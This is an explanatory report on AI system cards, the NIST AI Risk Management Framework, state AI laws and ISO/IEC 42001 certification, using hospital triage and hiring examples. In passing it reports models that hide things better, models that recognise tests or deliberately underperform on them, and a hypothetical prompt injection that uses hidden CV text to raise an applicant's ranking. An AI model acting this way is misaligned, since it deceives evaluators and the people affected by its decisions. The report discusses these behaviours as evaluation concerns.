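Conversely, many system cards are mainly about a model. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI explains that it ran its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, to check that the model itself behaves well. It also ran its jailbreak tests without those safeguards. This is sensible, because filters could otherwise mask weaknesses in the model. But buyers will often be wrong if they assume that a number in a system card describes the finished system.

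Product documentation can also end up in odd places. On 29 September OpenAI documented "dots", its always-on agents, in an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card, though an agent that runs all the time seems to need a document of its own. The documentation for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, is in an addendum to the same card, so Terra's users also need to read about Astra.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a "model card" for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, alongside system cards for larger releases. This is a reasonable way to distinguish a single component from a product, but others don't follow it. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, a review with "The System Card" in its title, calls the document "only an OpenAI model card". Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns developers' safety documents into trading cards, uses "model cards" for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's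 releases.

The OpenAI page also links to the company's "transparency reports", which could be confused with the reports on frontier models that state laws now require. The linked reports cover requests for user data, content moderation and child safety.

A reader can avoid most of this confusion by ignoring the title and checking which model version was tested for each result, which tools it had, and whether the safeguards were on.

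### Who reads a system card

Few ordinary users will read sixteen pages on biological capabilities. Most readers are professionals, who differ in what they can do in response.

Outside researchers can look for weak tests in a system card and rerun any tests that are public. Turner and Mowshowitz had both published reviews of the GPT-6.2 card within four days of its release. Neither can make OpenAI change anything, but both can explain to a wider audience what is new and what looks doubtful.

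Journalists can turn a technical admission into news. The day after OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card, The Next Web ran *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), whose headline also claimed that the model "admits it is better at hiding". OpenAI, not the model, admitted this in point five of its safety overview, but the story still brought the finding to people who would never open the card.

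Rival developers can copy a good test or safeguard from a system card and see how much their own documents have to disclose to match it. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's cards lack much of what Anthropic's contain, and a company might want to come out ahead in such comparisons.

Officials who have the staff and access can compare a developer's ratings with their own test results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran its own cybersecurity tests on GPT-6.2 Astra. In California, a card can also include legally required information, which gives officials there another reason to read it.

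Large customers have the most direct choice, because they can delay a purchase or limit what they let an agent do. An employer worried about instructions hidden in CVs could stop the agent from sending emails or changing records. But the employer can't learn from a refusal rate for biological requests whether the software ranks older women fairly, so it would have to test that on its own applicants or make the vendor do so.

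This list omits job applicants. Meta's cards were at least addressed to the people the system affected and pointed them to some settings, whereas the GPT-6.2 card gives applicants nothing similar to do.

### Can a developer mark its own work?

OpenAI chooses the tests, runs many of them, sets the thresholds, interprets the results and then approves its own product for release. The objection is that a company with billions of dollars at stake will tend to judge its product ready. The process involves so many choices that this can happen without anyone falsifying a number.

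For example, OpenAI built a set of difficult test conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly. A test made from an old model's failures tends to make any new model look better by comparison, since the old one starts with a low score by design. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its jailbreak tests, where it expected the earlier models to do worse because it had designed the attacks to beat them. To make the test fairer, it took half the attacks from an automated attacker that it had not used to produce training data. This helps to show that the new model's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't make the gap between old and new models a fair measure of progress.

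OpenAI has also dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models score so well on them. This is reasonable, but it makes results harder to track over time. The company warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones because its policies, datasets and grading change.

Defenders of publication usually say that it lets other people check a developer's work and compare it with competitors' work. There is decent evidence that it allows checking. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in, which fits the Critical rating OpenAI had given them.

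However, that result supports a statement against OpenAI's interest. When a developer reports that its model is dangerous, readers have little reason to suspect it of exaggerating (except perhaps to impress investors). The claim that the safeguards are good enough needs more scrutiny, but AISI tested with the safeguards off. SecureBio did test the released safeguards, and they blocked every request in its DNA-screening test, but that test covered only one task in one field.

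Readers may also prompt a developer to correct a system card. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of the alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. It also removed a chart that it considered confusing. Two weeks later, it corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health questions because a configuration error had made them wrong. The public change log includes these revisions but doesn't record whether outside criticism prompted them.

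System cards are less useful for comparing models, because developers choose different tests and even OpenAI's own cards aren't fully comparable from one release to the next. Free Systems offers its trading cards partly to help find gaps in companies' reporting. These gaps are often easier to spot than meaningful differences between scores.

Timing weakens the reply further. AISI published its results two weeks after GPT-6.2's release, and SecureBio published a day later. (Some cards have also arrived late, or not at all.) The outside work that demonstrably changed GPT-6.2 Astra happened before the card existed, when SecureBio found the low refusal rate and OpenAI responded within about a week. SecureBio chose its own methods, but it could run the test only because OpenAI gave it access to versions the public can't use. Publication is valuable, but on this evidence early access for outside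 testers does more to make a model safer.

### Security information that deployers can use

Sidhpurwala and colleagues look at system cards from the point of view of a company that runs the software. A card describes how a system performed in tests at release. Its operators also need to know which flaws have been found since, whether their version has them, and what to do until they are fixed.

Software companies already share information about security flaws through a public catalogue called CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each flaw in the catalogue has a number, which security staff can look up to check whether the flaw affects the versions they run and then install the fix. *Blueprints of Trust* proposes a "Hazard-Aware System Card" that would list CVE numbers for an AI system's security flaws and a new kind of number, an AI Safety Hazard ID, for safety problems that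 don't fit CVE. The card would also cover the system's intended use, its models and data, its test results, and its known limits and biases. Developers would update the card as they fixed flaws.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain kind of hidden text in a CV moves an applicant to the top of the ranking. The vendor gives the problem a hazard number, fixes it in version 2.1 of its software, and lists the hazard number and the fix on the card. An employer running version 2.0 then knows that its software has the flaw and needs an upgrade. Until it upgrades, it could strip hidden text from CVs or have a person check the top candidates. An employer given only a 99.79 percent success rate against prompt injection would know that some attacks get through, but not which ones or what to do about them.

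The paper also recommends publishing cards in a format that software can read. A large company might use hundreds of programs, and nobody will reread hundreds of PDFs every week to see what has changed.

The approach works better for a flaw with a specific fix, such as hidden text in a CV, than for a pattern across thousands of decisions, such as a tendency to reject qualified older women. An update that reduces that tendency might make something else worse. The vendor could still give the pattern a number, but a claim that it was "fixed in version 2.1" would be much harder to check.

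The earlier proposal for model cards, which this one builds on, also has a loophole. Its "scope" section lets developers exclude known issues that they can't or don't intend to fix. Buyers would benefit from knowing about such issues, but a developer could also use the section to declare an embarrassing problem out of scope. Hazard numbers would be more useful if outside researchers could get one for a flaw without the developer's agreement, as they sometimes can with CVEs.

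## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, a guide for organisations

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide to making and recording decisions about managing AI risks. A hospital that buys AI software, for example, can use it to decide which staff should check the software's work and who may switch it off, which the developer's system card doesn't cover. The framework contains no test results and describes no particular model.

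Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Executive Summary*, the agency held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary and is intended for organisations of any size, in any industry, that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems.

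The framework is abstract, so an invented example may help. An emergency department is considering a triage tool that uses nurses' notes and patients' vital signs to rank everyone in the waiting room by urgency. The vendor trained it on records from other hospitals. Nurses do the ranking now and would be able to overrule the tool.

### Seven traits of a trustworthy system

The first part of the framework describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. For the triage tool, they mean roughly the following.

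1. Valid and reliable: the sickest patients come out near the top, in this hospital as well as in the vendor's tests.
2. Safe: a wrong ranking doesn't leave someone with a heart attack sitting unobserved for three hours.
3. Secure and resilient: outsiders can't tamper with the rankings, and the department can cope if the software goes down.
4. Accountable and transparent: staff know who answers for the tool, and patients can find out that the hospital uses it.
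5. Explainable and interpretable: a nurse can see why the tool put one patient above another.
6. Privacy-enhanced: the vendor gets no more patient data than it needs.
7. Fair, with harmful bias managed: the tool doesn't keep underrating patients from particular groups.

These traits can conflict. To check whether the tool treats patients fairly whatever language they speak, the hospital has to record each patient's language and link it to their medical outcome, which means handling more sensitive data. The framework has no formula for settling this, so the hospital has to decide, and ideally records its reasons.

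### Four functions and the records they produce

The second part, the Core, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a single system. NIST splits the functions into 19 categories and those into 72 subcategories, each of which briefly describes something the organisation should have in place.

Under GOVERN 2.1, a subcategory of govern, the organisation documents who is responsible for AI risks and how those people communicate, and makes sure that staff understand these arrangements. The hospital could do this on one page, stating that the chief medical officer decides whether to use the triage tool, the head of emergency nursing can suspend it at any hour, and a data analyst reports to both every month. Without that page, a night nurse who notices strange rankings might tell the IT staff,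 who might assume that the doctors already know.

Under MAP 1.1, the organisation documents what the system is for, who will use it and where, and which laws and expectations apply. The hospital writes that the tool will rank adults who walk in, but not children or people who arrive by ambulance. The team also compares the hospital's patients with those in the vendor's tests. Almost all of the vendor's test patients spoke English, while one in eight of the hospital's patients needs an interpreter. The purchasing manager has to ask the vendor for results on patients who need interpreters, which the vendor doesn't have.

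Under MEASURE 2.11, the organisation evaluates fairness and bias, then documents the results. The analyst runs the tool on last year's records, where it can't affect anyone's care, and picks out the 400 patients who turned out to be critically ill.

| Critically ill patients | Number | Ranked as low urgency | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 36 | 9% |
| No interpreter needed | 350 | 22 | 6.3% |
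| Interpreter needed | 50 | 14 | 28% |

The analyst suspects that nurses write shorter notes while they wait for an interpreter, which gives the software less information. A vendor could easily miss this because it depends on how one department works.

Under MANAGE 2.4, the organisation sets up a way to override or deactivate a system that isn't performing as intended, and assigns people to do it. The chief medical officer decides that nurses will rank patients who need an interpreter without the tool. The head of nursing will suspend it for everyone if it misses more than a set share of critically ill patients in any month. The resulting records are a signed decision, the limit, and a log of every time a nurse overrules the tool.

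The hospital also has to decide when to repeat this work, because the framework sets no deadline. Under GOVERN 1.5, it plans its own monitoring and reviews, including how often they happen. A sensible hospital would rerun the analyst's test whenever the vendor changes the model.

All of this work depends on people inside the hospital. If the analyst writes up the 28 percent figure and the chief medical officer files it unread, the hospital still has a dangerous tool, even though the problem is well documented. NIST wouldn't find out, because it doesn't inspect organisations.

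### The Playbook and the profiles

The framework's 72 subcategories are short statements that leave a lot to work out, so NIST publishes a companion Playbook with suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and further reading for each one. Organisations can use the parts they need, since NIST did not intend the Playbook as a checklist to complete in full.

A profile adapts the framework to one industry, technology or use. The best-known is the Generative AI Profile, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST released it on 26 July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and suggests just over 200 actions, arranged under the framework's subcategories.

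If the triage vendor adds a language model that summarises each patient's complaint for the doctor, the hospital has to worry about the summaries as well as the ranking. One of the twelve risks is "confabulation", in which a model confidently produces something false, such as a summary that mentions an allergy the patient doesn't have. Other risks in the profile, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, hardly concern an emergency department but matter a great deal to the company that trained the model.

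### What "aligned with NIST" can mean

NIST doesn't certify organisations that follow the framework (those that want a certificate can use ISO/IEC 42001), so a vendor that describes itself as "aligned with NIST" is usually relying on its own assessment. The phrase can cover very different amounts of work, because the framework lets organisations choose which parts to apply and doesn't set a maximum level of risk. One vendor might have tested its triage tool at ten hospitals and withdrawn it from two, while another might have held two meetings and filled in a spreadsheet with 72 rows. Both could call themselves aligned without clearly making a false claim.

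At best, the statement means that the vendor has assigned responsibilities, looked for risks and kept records. It can't mean that NIST examined the product, that the product works or that the remaining risk is acceptable for this hospital's patients. A buyer would learn more by asking which version or profile the vendor used, which products the work covered and which subcategories it left out. The buyer could also ask to see the record for MEASURE 2.11. A vendor with good results has good reason to share them, if only in confidence.

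Most of these records stay inside the organisation that made them, since NIST doesn't require anyone to publish them. Patients who need an interpreter would probably never hear about the 28 percent. The hospital's lawyers might prefer to keep the figure private, because an injured patient could use a record showing that the hospital knew about a problem and carried on. This legal risk gives organisations a reason not to look for problems too thoroughly.

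### How Colorado and Texas gave the framework legal weight

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, which play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and the like, to run a risk-management programme. The programme had to be reasonable considering the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework, as well as the deployer's size and how it used the system.

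The act also let the state attorney general demand a deployer's risk-management policy, impact assessments and supporting records, which the deployer had to hand over within 90 days. The public could not get these documents from the attorney general, because the act exempted them from Colorado's open-records law.

The hospital's test result could have mattered here, since the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination included unlawful treatment based on limited proficiency in English. (Whether the act would have reached the triage tool is less certain, because it exempted some AI recommendations that a health-care provider has to act on.)

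Colorado's act included a defence for organisations that found and fixed their own violations. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* also has a defence, but it differs from Colorado's in almost every detail.

| | Colorado's 2024 act | Texas's act |
|---|---|---|
| NIST document named | The AI RMF, together with ISO/IEC 42001 | The Generative AI Profile |
| Alternatives | A recognised framework about as strict as the act or stricter, or one the attorney general designates | Another recognised framework |
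| Level required | Compliance | Substantial compliance |
| How the defendant found the violation | Feedback, adversarial testing or internal review | Internal review |
| Must the defendant have fixed it? | Yes | Not as part of this defence |

In Colorado, the defendant had to prove all of this and could use the defence only in a case brought by the attorney general. The defence did not apply if a patient sued the hospital under another law.

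Under the Texas act, following a framework such as NIST's gives a company a defence only if it also discovers the violation through an internal review. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a law firm's guide for clients, slightly overstates this protection by describing it as a safe harbour for substantial compliance with recognised frameworks. A company that discovers the violation through testing or a complaint has a defence even if it has never followed NIST's guidance.

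The Texas defence also protects against fairly narrow liability. The act forbids deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent, so the hospital's 28 percent would not be enough to show a violation. The hospital would more easily break the rule that health-care providers must tell patients when they use AI in their treatment, normally by the date the treatment starts. Even then, the attorney general has to give 60 days' notice and can't sue if the hospital fixes the problem within that time and documents how. The defence matters most for violations that can't be fixed, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

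Texas's investigations may encourage good record-keeping more than its legal defence does. After a complaint, the attorney general can ask for information on a system's purpose, inputs, outputs, performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring. A hospital that has done its mapping and measuring already has most of this information on file. These provisions took effect on 1 January 2026 (Texas Legislature, 2025).

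### Colorado's repeal and the incentive to adopt

Colorado's act never took effect. Businesses complained that it was too complex, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The replacement drops the duties to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. It also removes the old defences, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Companies instead get 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them. This right ends in 2030, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). People who receive an adverse automated decision can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have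 a human reconsider the decision.

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the US privacy group EPIC objects that the state removed important safety and testing requirements. Lawyers at Goodwin expect companies to do much of that work anyway. The new law divides liability for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. Each therefore has a reason to test its software and keep proof that it took care.

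This argument is plausible for a vendor that sells to hundreds of employers and might face many discrimination claims, but it is weaker for a single hospital. The law firms also describe the new law's effect on hospitals differently. Davis Wright Tremaine says organisations under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, are largely exempt, while Goodwin emphasises that the law narrowed their exemption.

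The legal incentive to adopt the framework is weaker than it looked in 2024. Companies had two years to prepare for a Colorado defence that no court ever considered. The Texas defence is in force, but companies can easily do without it. Customers' questions about NIST may now give vendors a stronger reason to adopt the framework, though customers can't easily check the answers.

### A framework under revision

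NIST is still revising version 1.0. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. At a briefing on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed a revised framework among its future work, but it had not published one by early December. A vendor's guide called *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) states that no such version has been released as a single document.

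GOVERN 3, a category of the govern function, covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so it is an obvious candidate for removal or rewriting. The future of MEASURE 2.11 is harder to predict. The order doesn't mention tests for bias, and the vendor's guide stresses that the subcategory is still there, but an editor could read "equity" broadly. The hospital can test its tool on patients who need interpreters whatever NIST decides, but if NIST removes the subcategory, the hospital would have less official guidance to cite when someone asks why the test is worth paying for.

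The revision could also affect state law. The Texas defence refers to the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile, so if NIST rewrites that profile, it changes what a defendant must comply with to use the defence, without any action by the Texas legislature. The Action Plan's order names only the framework, but the profile's twelve risks include harmful bias, environmental impacts and threats to the integrity of information. It would be odd for NIST to remove these subjects from the framework and leave them in the profile.

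The framework's name may change. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents other than statutes. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that agencies don't have to rewrite old documents. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI. NIST's main page on AI is dated 2017 but is now titled *Super intelligence*, and it still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". If the next version has a new title, a Texas court would probably still treat it as the latest version of the framework.

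NIST has continued to add to the framework. On 7 April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which will point operators to specific practices for managing risk when they use AI. The US government counts health care as critical infrastructure, so the profile could eventually be useful to the hospital.

Two newer projects cover work that the framework only outlines. In August NIST released a draft four-stage method for organisations to design their own AI tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The hospital's analyst could use a method like this. In November the agency published a report on a workshop about AI incidents, meaning cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. The announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists possible future work, including new resources for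 model developers and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. The hospital and the vendor would both want to know in advance who should do what if the triage tool failed badly.

### Useful flexibility, or too little to go on

The argument for leaving so much open is that organisations face very different dangers. A pass mark for a triage tool would be useless for a bank's fraud detector. NIST also finished the framework two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, and any technical thresholds it had set then would look very dated now. Because the framework is general, a company can use it to organise work it has to do for other reasons. *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), by the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts, notes that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a binding rule, but offers it as a way for a bank to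 meet several regulators' expectations with one programme.

The same generality is a serious weakness for frontier models. The framework says that when an AI system presents catastrophic risks, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. But it doesn't specify how to recognise such a risk or how much of it is too much. A developer could therefore work through all 72 NIST subcategories, decide that it tolerates a great deal of risk, and release the model. OpenAI's framework at least describes what a model must be able to do to count as Critical in cybersecurity, so outsiders can argue about whether a particular model qualifies.

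The measure function is also harder to apply to these models. The hospital could compare the triage tool's rankings with what later happened to the patients, but a frontier developer can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether its tests were accurate. Some models can now also recognise a test or deliberately do badly on one.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Anthony Barrett and Jessica Newman, tried to fill the gap with a profile for developers of general-purpose AI. They published the first full version in 2023. It keeps NIST's four functions and adds more specific guidance for the largest developers, such as setting limits on unacceptable risk in advance and using test results to decide whether to go ahead with a release. The profile is a good answer to the complaint that the framework is too general, because it fits much more demanding advice into the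 same structure. Following it is voluntary, though, and developers still choose their own limits.

### Does adopting it reduce harm?

The framework offers no evidence that adopting it reduces harm. NIST said in version 1.0 that it would work with others on ways to evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including whether it makes AI systems more trustworthy. The agency's website collects examples of organisations that use the framework, but these can only show that people find it usable.

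A proper test of the framework would be difficult. Comparing missed emergencies at hospitals that adopted it with those at similar hospitals that didn't could mislead, because careful hospitals are probably more likely to adopt it and would tend to have fewer accidents anyway. Adoption also means different things at different hospitals, since each picks its own subcategories. It would be easier to study one practice, such as testing a triage tool on local records before switching it on, and count how many critically ill patients the tool misses with and without that step.

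## ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard for managing AI

A vendor that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can pay an outside body to check its work and then show customers a certificate, unlike a vendor that only says it follows the NIST framework. Most people who ask for the certificate work in procurement or compliance and have to decide whether their organisation should buy the product.

A typical reader is an employer shopping for software to rank job applicants. Suppose a vendor has sixty staff, builds its software on a large developer's model, and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The employer needs to know what the auditors checked and whether any of it concerns the ranking software.

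### What the standard requires

India adopted the international text unchanged as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What the ranking vendor might have |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role, whom its AI affects, and which activities the management system covers | A written scope |
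| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | A policy from the chief executive and a named head of AI risk |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls | A limit on wrongly rejected applicants and a plan for staying under it |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Training records and dated versions of each document |
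| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | A new risk assessment before each major release |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits, have top management review them | An annual internal audit and minutes of the review |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | A log of failures, causes and fixes |

ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with ISO's other management standards. A vendor that already follows ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, therefore has many of the required processes in place. It also has some experience with the more unusual requirements, such as deciding whether climate change is relevant to its management system.

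Clause 6 contains most of the AI-specific work. The vendor has to assess how its system could affect individuals, groups and society, through both intended use and foreseeable misuse. For the ranking software, foreseeable misuse should include an employer letting it reject applicants without human review, even though the instructions forbid this. A companion document from 2025, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on these impact assessments, but organisations can't be certified for following it.

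Clause 10 contains the standard's strongest requirements. Suppose the vendor has decided that its software may wrongly reject no more than 10 percent of qualified applicants in any group, and a routine test finds that it rejects 40 percent of qualified women aged 50 and over. The vendor must control the problem and deal with its consequences, then look for the cause, check whether similar failures exist elsewhere, and later check whether the fix worked. Each step leaves a record that an auditor can ask to see.

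### Thirty-eight controls and the right to leave some out

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, which are measures for managing risk. Most are one sentence long, and they cover nine areas, including data, impact assessment, and relations with suppliers and customers.

Two of the standard's controls are useful to people outside the management team. Control A.3.3 calls for a way to report concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system, and the accompanying guidance recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals for staff who use it. Control A.8.3 calls for a way for "interested parties" to report harm. The standard defines that term broadly enough to include a rejected job applicant. A typical model card doesn't give applicants a comparable way to report harm.

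However, an organisation doesn't have to apply all 38. It works out which controls its risks call for, checks them against Annex A in case it has missed any, and adds others if it needs them. It then lists the necessary controls in a Statement of Applicability and justifies what it included and left out. Three lines from the ranking vendor's statement might look like this.

| Control | Applied? | Justification |
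|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.7 Technical documentation | Yes | Customers need it to set up and supervise the software |
| A.7.3 Acquisition of data | No | The vendor buys a finished model and trains nothing |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Yes | Applicants may want to report unfair rankings |

The employer has reason to ask the vendor about the second line. The exclusion may be fair if the vendor does no training. But if the vendor adjusted the model using past hiring decisions, it has left out a control on the data most likely to have made the software reject older women.

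This makes the statement much more useful to a buyer than the certificate. However, an organisation can justify leaving out a control by citing its own risk assessment, so a poor assessment can produce a statement that is short but consistent.

### How a model card can help to satisfy a control

Under control A.6.2.7, the organisation decides what technical documentation users, partners, supervisory authorities and other kinds of reader each need, and supplies it in a suitable form. The guidance in Annex B suggests including a description of the system and its purpose, instructions, technical assumptions, limitations such as error rates, and ways for operators to monitor or influence the system.

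A model card in the 2018 format covers much of this, particularly the intended uses, test results and limits. It doesn't normally explain how to run the software or what to do when it fails, so the ranking vendor would have to add an operating guide. An auditor could then check that the vendor had worked out who needed which document, and that a manager had approved both, they matched the current version, and customers had received them.

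The auditor wouldn't necessarily object to a card that gave only the overall error rate of 5.8 percent and left out the 40 percent. Annex B offers error rates as an example of a limitation to document, but this control doesn't call for separate results for each group.

Another control, A.9.4, gives model cards some force they otherwise lack. It has the organisation make sure that people use an AI system in line with its intended uses and documentation. If the employer were certified itself and applied this control, its auditor could cite it for letting the software reject applicants unsupervised.

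### From scope to renewal

Certifiers of management systems work under a general rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets out a three-year cycle.

1. Scope: the vendor decides which products and activities its management system covers, and agrees with a certifier what the certificate will include.
2. Document review: auditors read the policy, risk assessments, Statement of Applicability and other core documents, and judge whether the vendor is ready for a full audit.
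3. Audit of operation: auditors interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. They might pick one release and ask for its risk assessment, test results and approval.
4. Certificate: someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit makes the decision. The vendor has to correct any major failure first, and needs an acceptable plan for the minor ones.
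5. Surveillance: auditors return at least once a year for a smaller check, including a look at what the vendor did about earlier findings.
6. Renewal: the certifier audits the whole system again before the three years run out.

The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the vendor stops meeting the requirements. That can cost the vendor sales, but it isn't a legal penalty.

Openlayer, which sells software for testing and monitoring AI, estimates that certification takes six to twelve months and that the first audit costs from $5,000 to more than $30,000. It also blames a shortage of auditors for limited adoption. These are a vendor's rough figures, but they suggest that a company with sixty staff could afford the audit, and that the cheaper audits can't involve many days of an expert's time. Auditors work from samples, and a short audit could easily miss the test that matters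 most to the employer.

### Who checks the certifiers

The vendor pays its certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. The main protection is accreditation, in which a national body assesses the certifier's procedures and watches some of its auditors at work. This body is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States and UKAS in Britain. The general rules for certifiers also forbid them from advising clients on how to set up the management systems they certify.

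Unaccredited companies can sell certificates, so a buyer should look up the certifier with the accreditor. Secondhand information isn't reliable. For example, Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had received its certificate from Schellman, an ANAB-accredited certifier. An unsigned guide, ai-era.pages.dev's *ISO/IEC 42001*, dates Schellman's accreditation to January 2026, though Schellman had used it a year earlier.

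The same guide describes ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for certifiers that sets requirements for auditors' competence, the calculation of audit time and the certification documents. Competence matters because an auditor who knows only information security could confirm that the vendor had a test plan but miss that the plan ignored age. The rules on time should make it harder for certifiers to compete on price by offering very short audits.

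Anthropic and other early adopters got their certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Customers can ask whether the certifiers have applied the new standard's requirements in their audits since then.

### What the auditor sees and what the buyer sees

The auditor can read the vendor's risk assessments, internal audits, failure log and minutes, while the public usually gets a certificate and a sentence or two on its scope. The standard requires information on the necessary controls to be available to interested parties "as appropriate", and in practice the vendor decides what is appropriate.

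Some vendors share more on request. 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a help page from a company that sells AI voice agents, offers the certificate and scope statement to anyone, and a package that includes the Statement of Applicability to customers who need a closer look. The ranking vendor has no obvious reason to refuse the same request, and the employer would learn something from a refusal too.

Three large AI companies differ in how clearly they state what their certificates cover.

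| Company | Stated scope | What a buyer still needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "our AI management system" | Which products and activities that includes |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Whether a certificate covers any other product it uses |
| OpenAI | None in its compliance table for enterprise products | Whether it holds a certificate, and for what |

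Anthropic's announcement names no products and refers customers to its Trust Center for the certificate. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* is more specific and directs customers to Microsoft's Service Trust Portal for the certificate and audit report. Buying a certified product doesn't certify the buyer, and the overview warns that customers who want their own certificate must hire an assessor to examine their organisation and how they have set up Copilot.

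It is unclear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A tracker of vendors' security credentials, stackposture.pages.dev, listed one as verified in June 2026, but gave no scope. Another tracker, TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, lists "No / not disclosed". The enterprise products table in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, covers three security or privacy audit programmes and does not include ISO/IEC 42001. Customers who care about certification should ask OpenAI for the certificate, because a tracker listing is of very little use without a scope.

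None of these certificates would cover the ranking vendor, even if it used one of these companies' models, because each certificate applies to the developer's organisation. The vendor chose how to turn applicants' CVs into a ranking, and the employer needs evidence about that work.

### What certification adds to the NIST framework

NIST publishes a crosswalk that maps its framework to ISO/IEC 42001, which helps organisations use the same records for both. A glossary on explore-agentic-astro.pages.dev describes the standard as the structure that an auditor samples, and the NIST framework as the risk work done inside it. By the glossary's estimate, combining the two sets of controls takes about two days once an organisation has settled its scope.

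ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework overlap a great deal. The hospital that tested a triage tool under the NIST framework could reuse its records roughly as follows.

| The hospital's record | NIST subcategory | Closest part of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may suspend the tool | GOVERN 2.1 | Clause 5.3 and control A.3.2, on roles |
| Which patients it is for | MAP 1.1 | Clauses 4.1 and 6.1.4, on context and impact |
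| Results for patients who need an interpreter | MEASURE 2.11 | Control A.5.4, on effects on individuals and groups |
| How to take it out of use | MANAGE 2.4 | Guidance on control A.6.2.7, on plans for failures |

The NIST framework addresses fairness more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 because it has a subcategory on fairness, MEASURE 2.11. No control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 is specifically about fairness, which the standard covers through impact assessments and guidance on data quality.

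Certification mostly adds requirements that an organization can't opt out of. A hospital can call itself aligned with the NIST framework after choosing a handful of subcategories, but to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate it must conduct internal audits and management reviews, and an external auditor returns every year.

This matters for the hospital's worst case, in which the chief medical officer never reads the analyst's figure of 28 percent for patients who need an interpreter. Top management at a certified hospital has to review trends in test results and failures, and an auditor could ask what it decided about this figure. But the auditor might not check that record. The hospital must also have treated 28 percent as a failure, a judgement the standard leaves to the hospital.

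### How much weight to give the certificate

A certificate is most useful to a buyer because an outside auditor has checked that the vendor has named people responsible for AI risks, assessed those risks, and followed up on problems. Buyers couldn't realistically check this for every vendor, and most vendors wouldn't let them. A system card can contain far more technical detail, but its readers can't see whether anyone at the vendor acts on the findings.

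Unlike test results, the certificate also gives the employer some evidence of how the vendor will handle future failures. The ranking software will change after the employer buys it, and a vendor that reliably investigates failures is more likely to catch new ones. If the vendor doesn't do this, even good test results could be out of date within months without anyone noticing.

The main objection is that the vendor decides much of what it is assessed on. It chooses which parts of the business the management system covers, so a certificate might apply to its interview-scheduling tool and not to its ranking software. The standard also defines "top management" by that scope, so if only one division is covered, its head counts as top management and the chief executive need not be involved.

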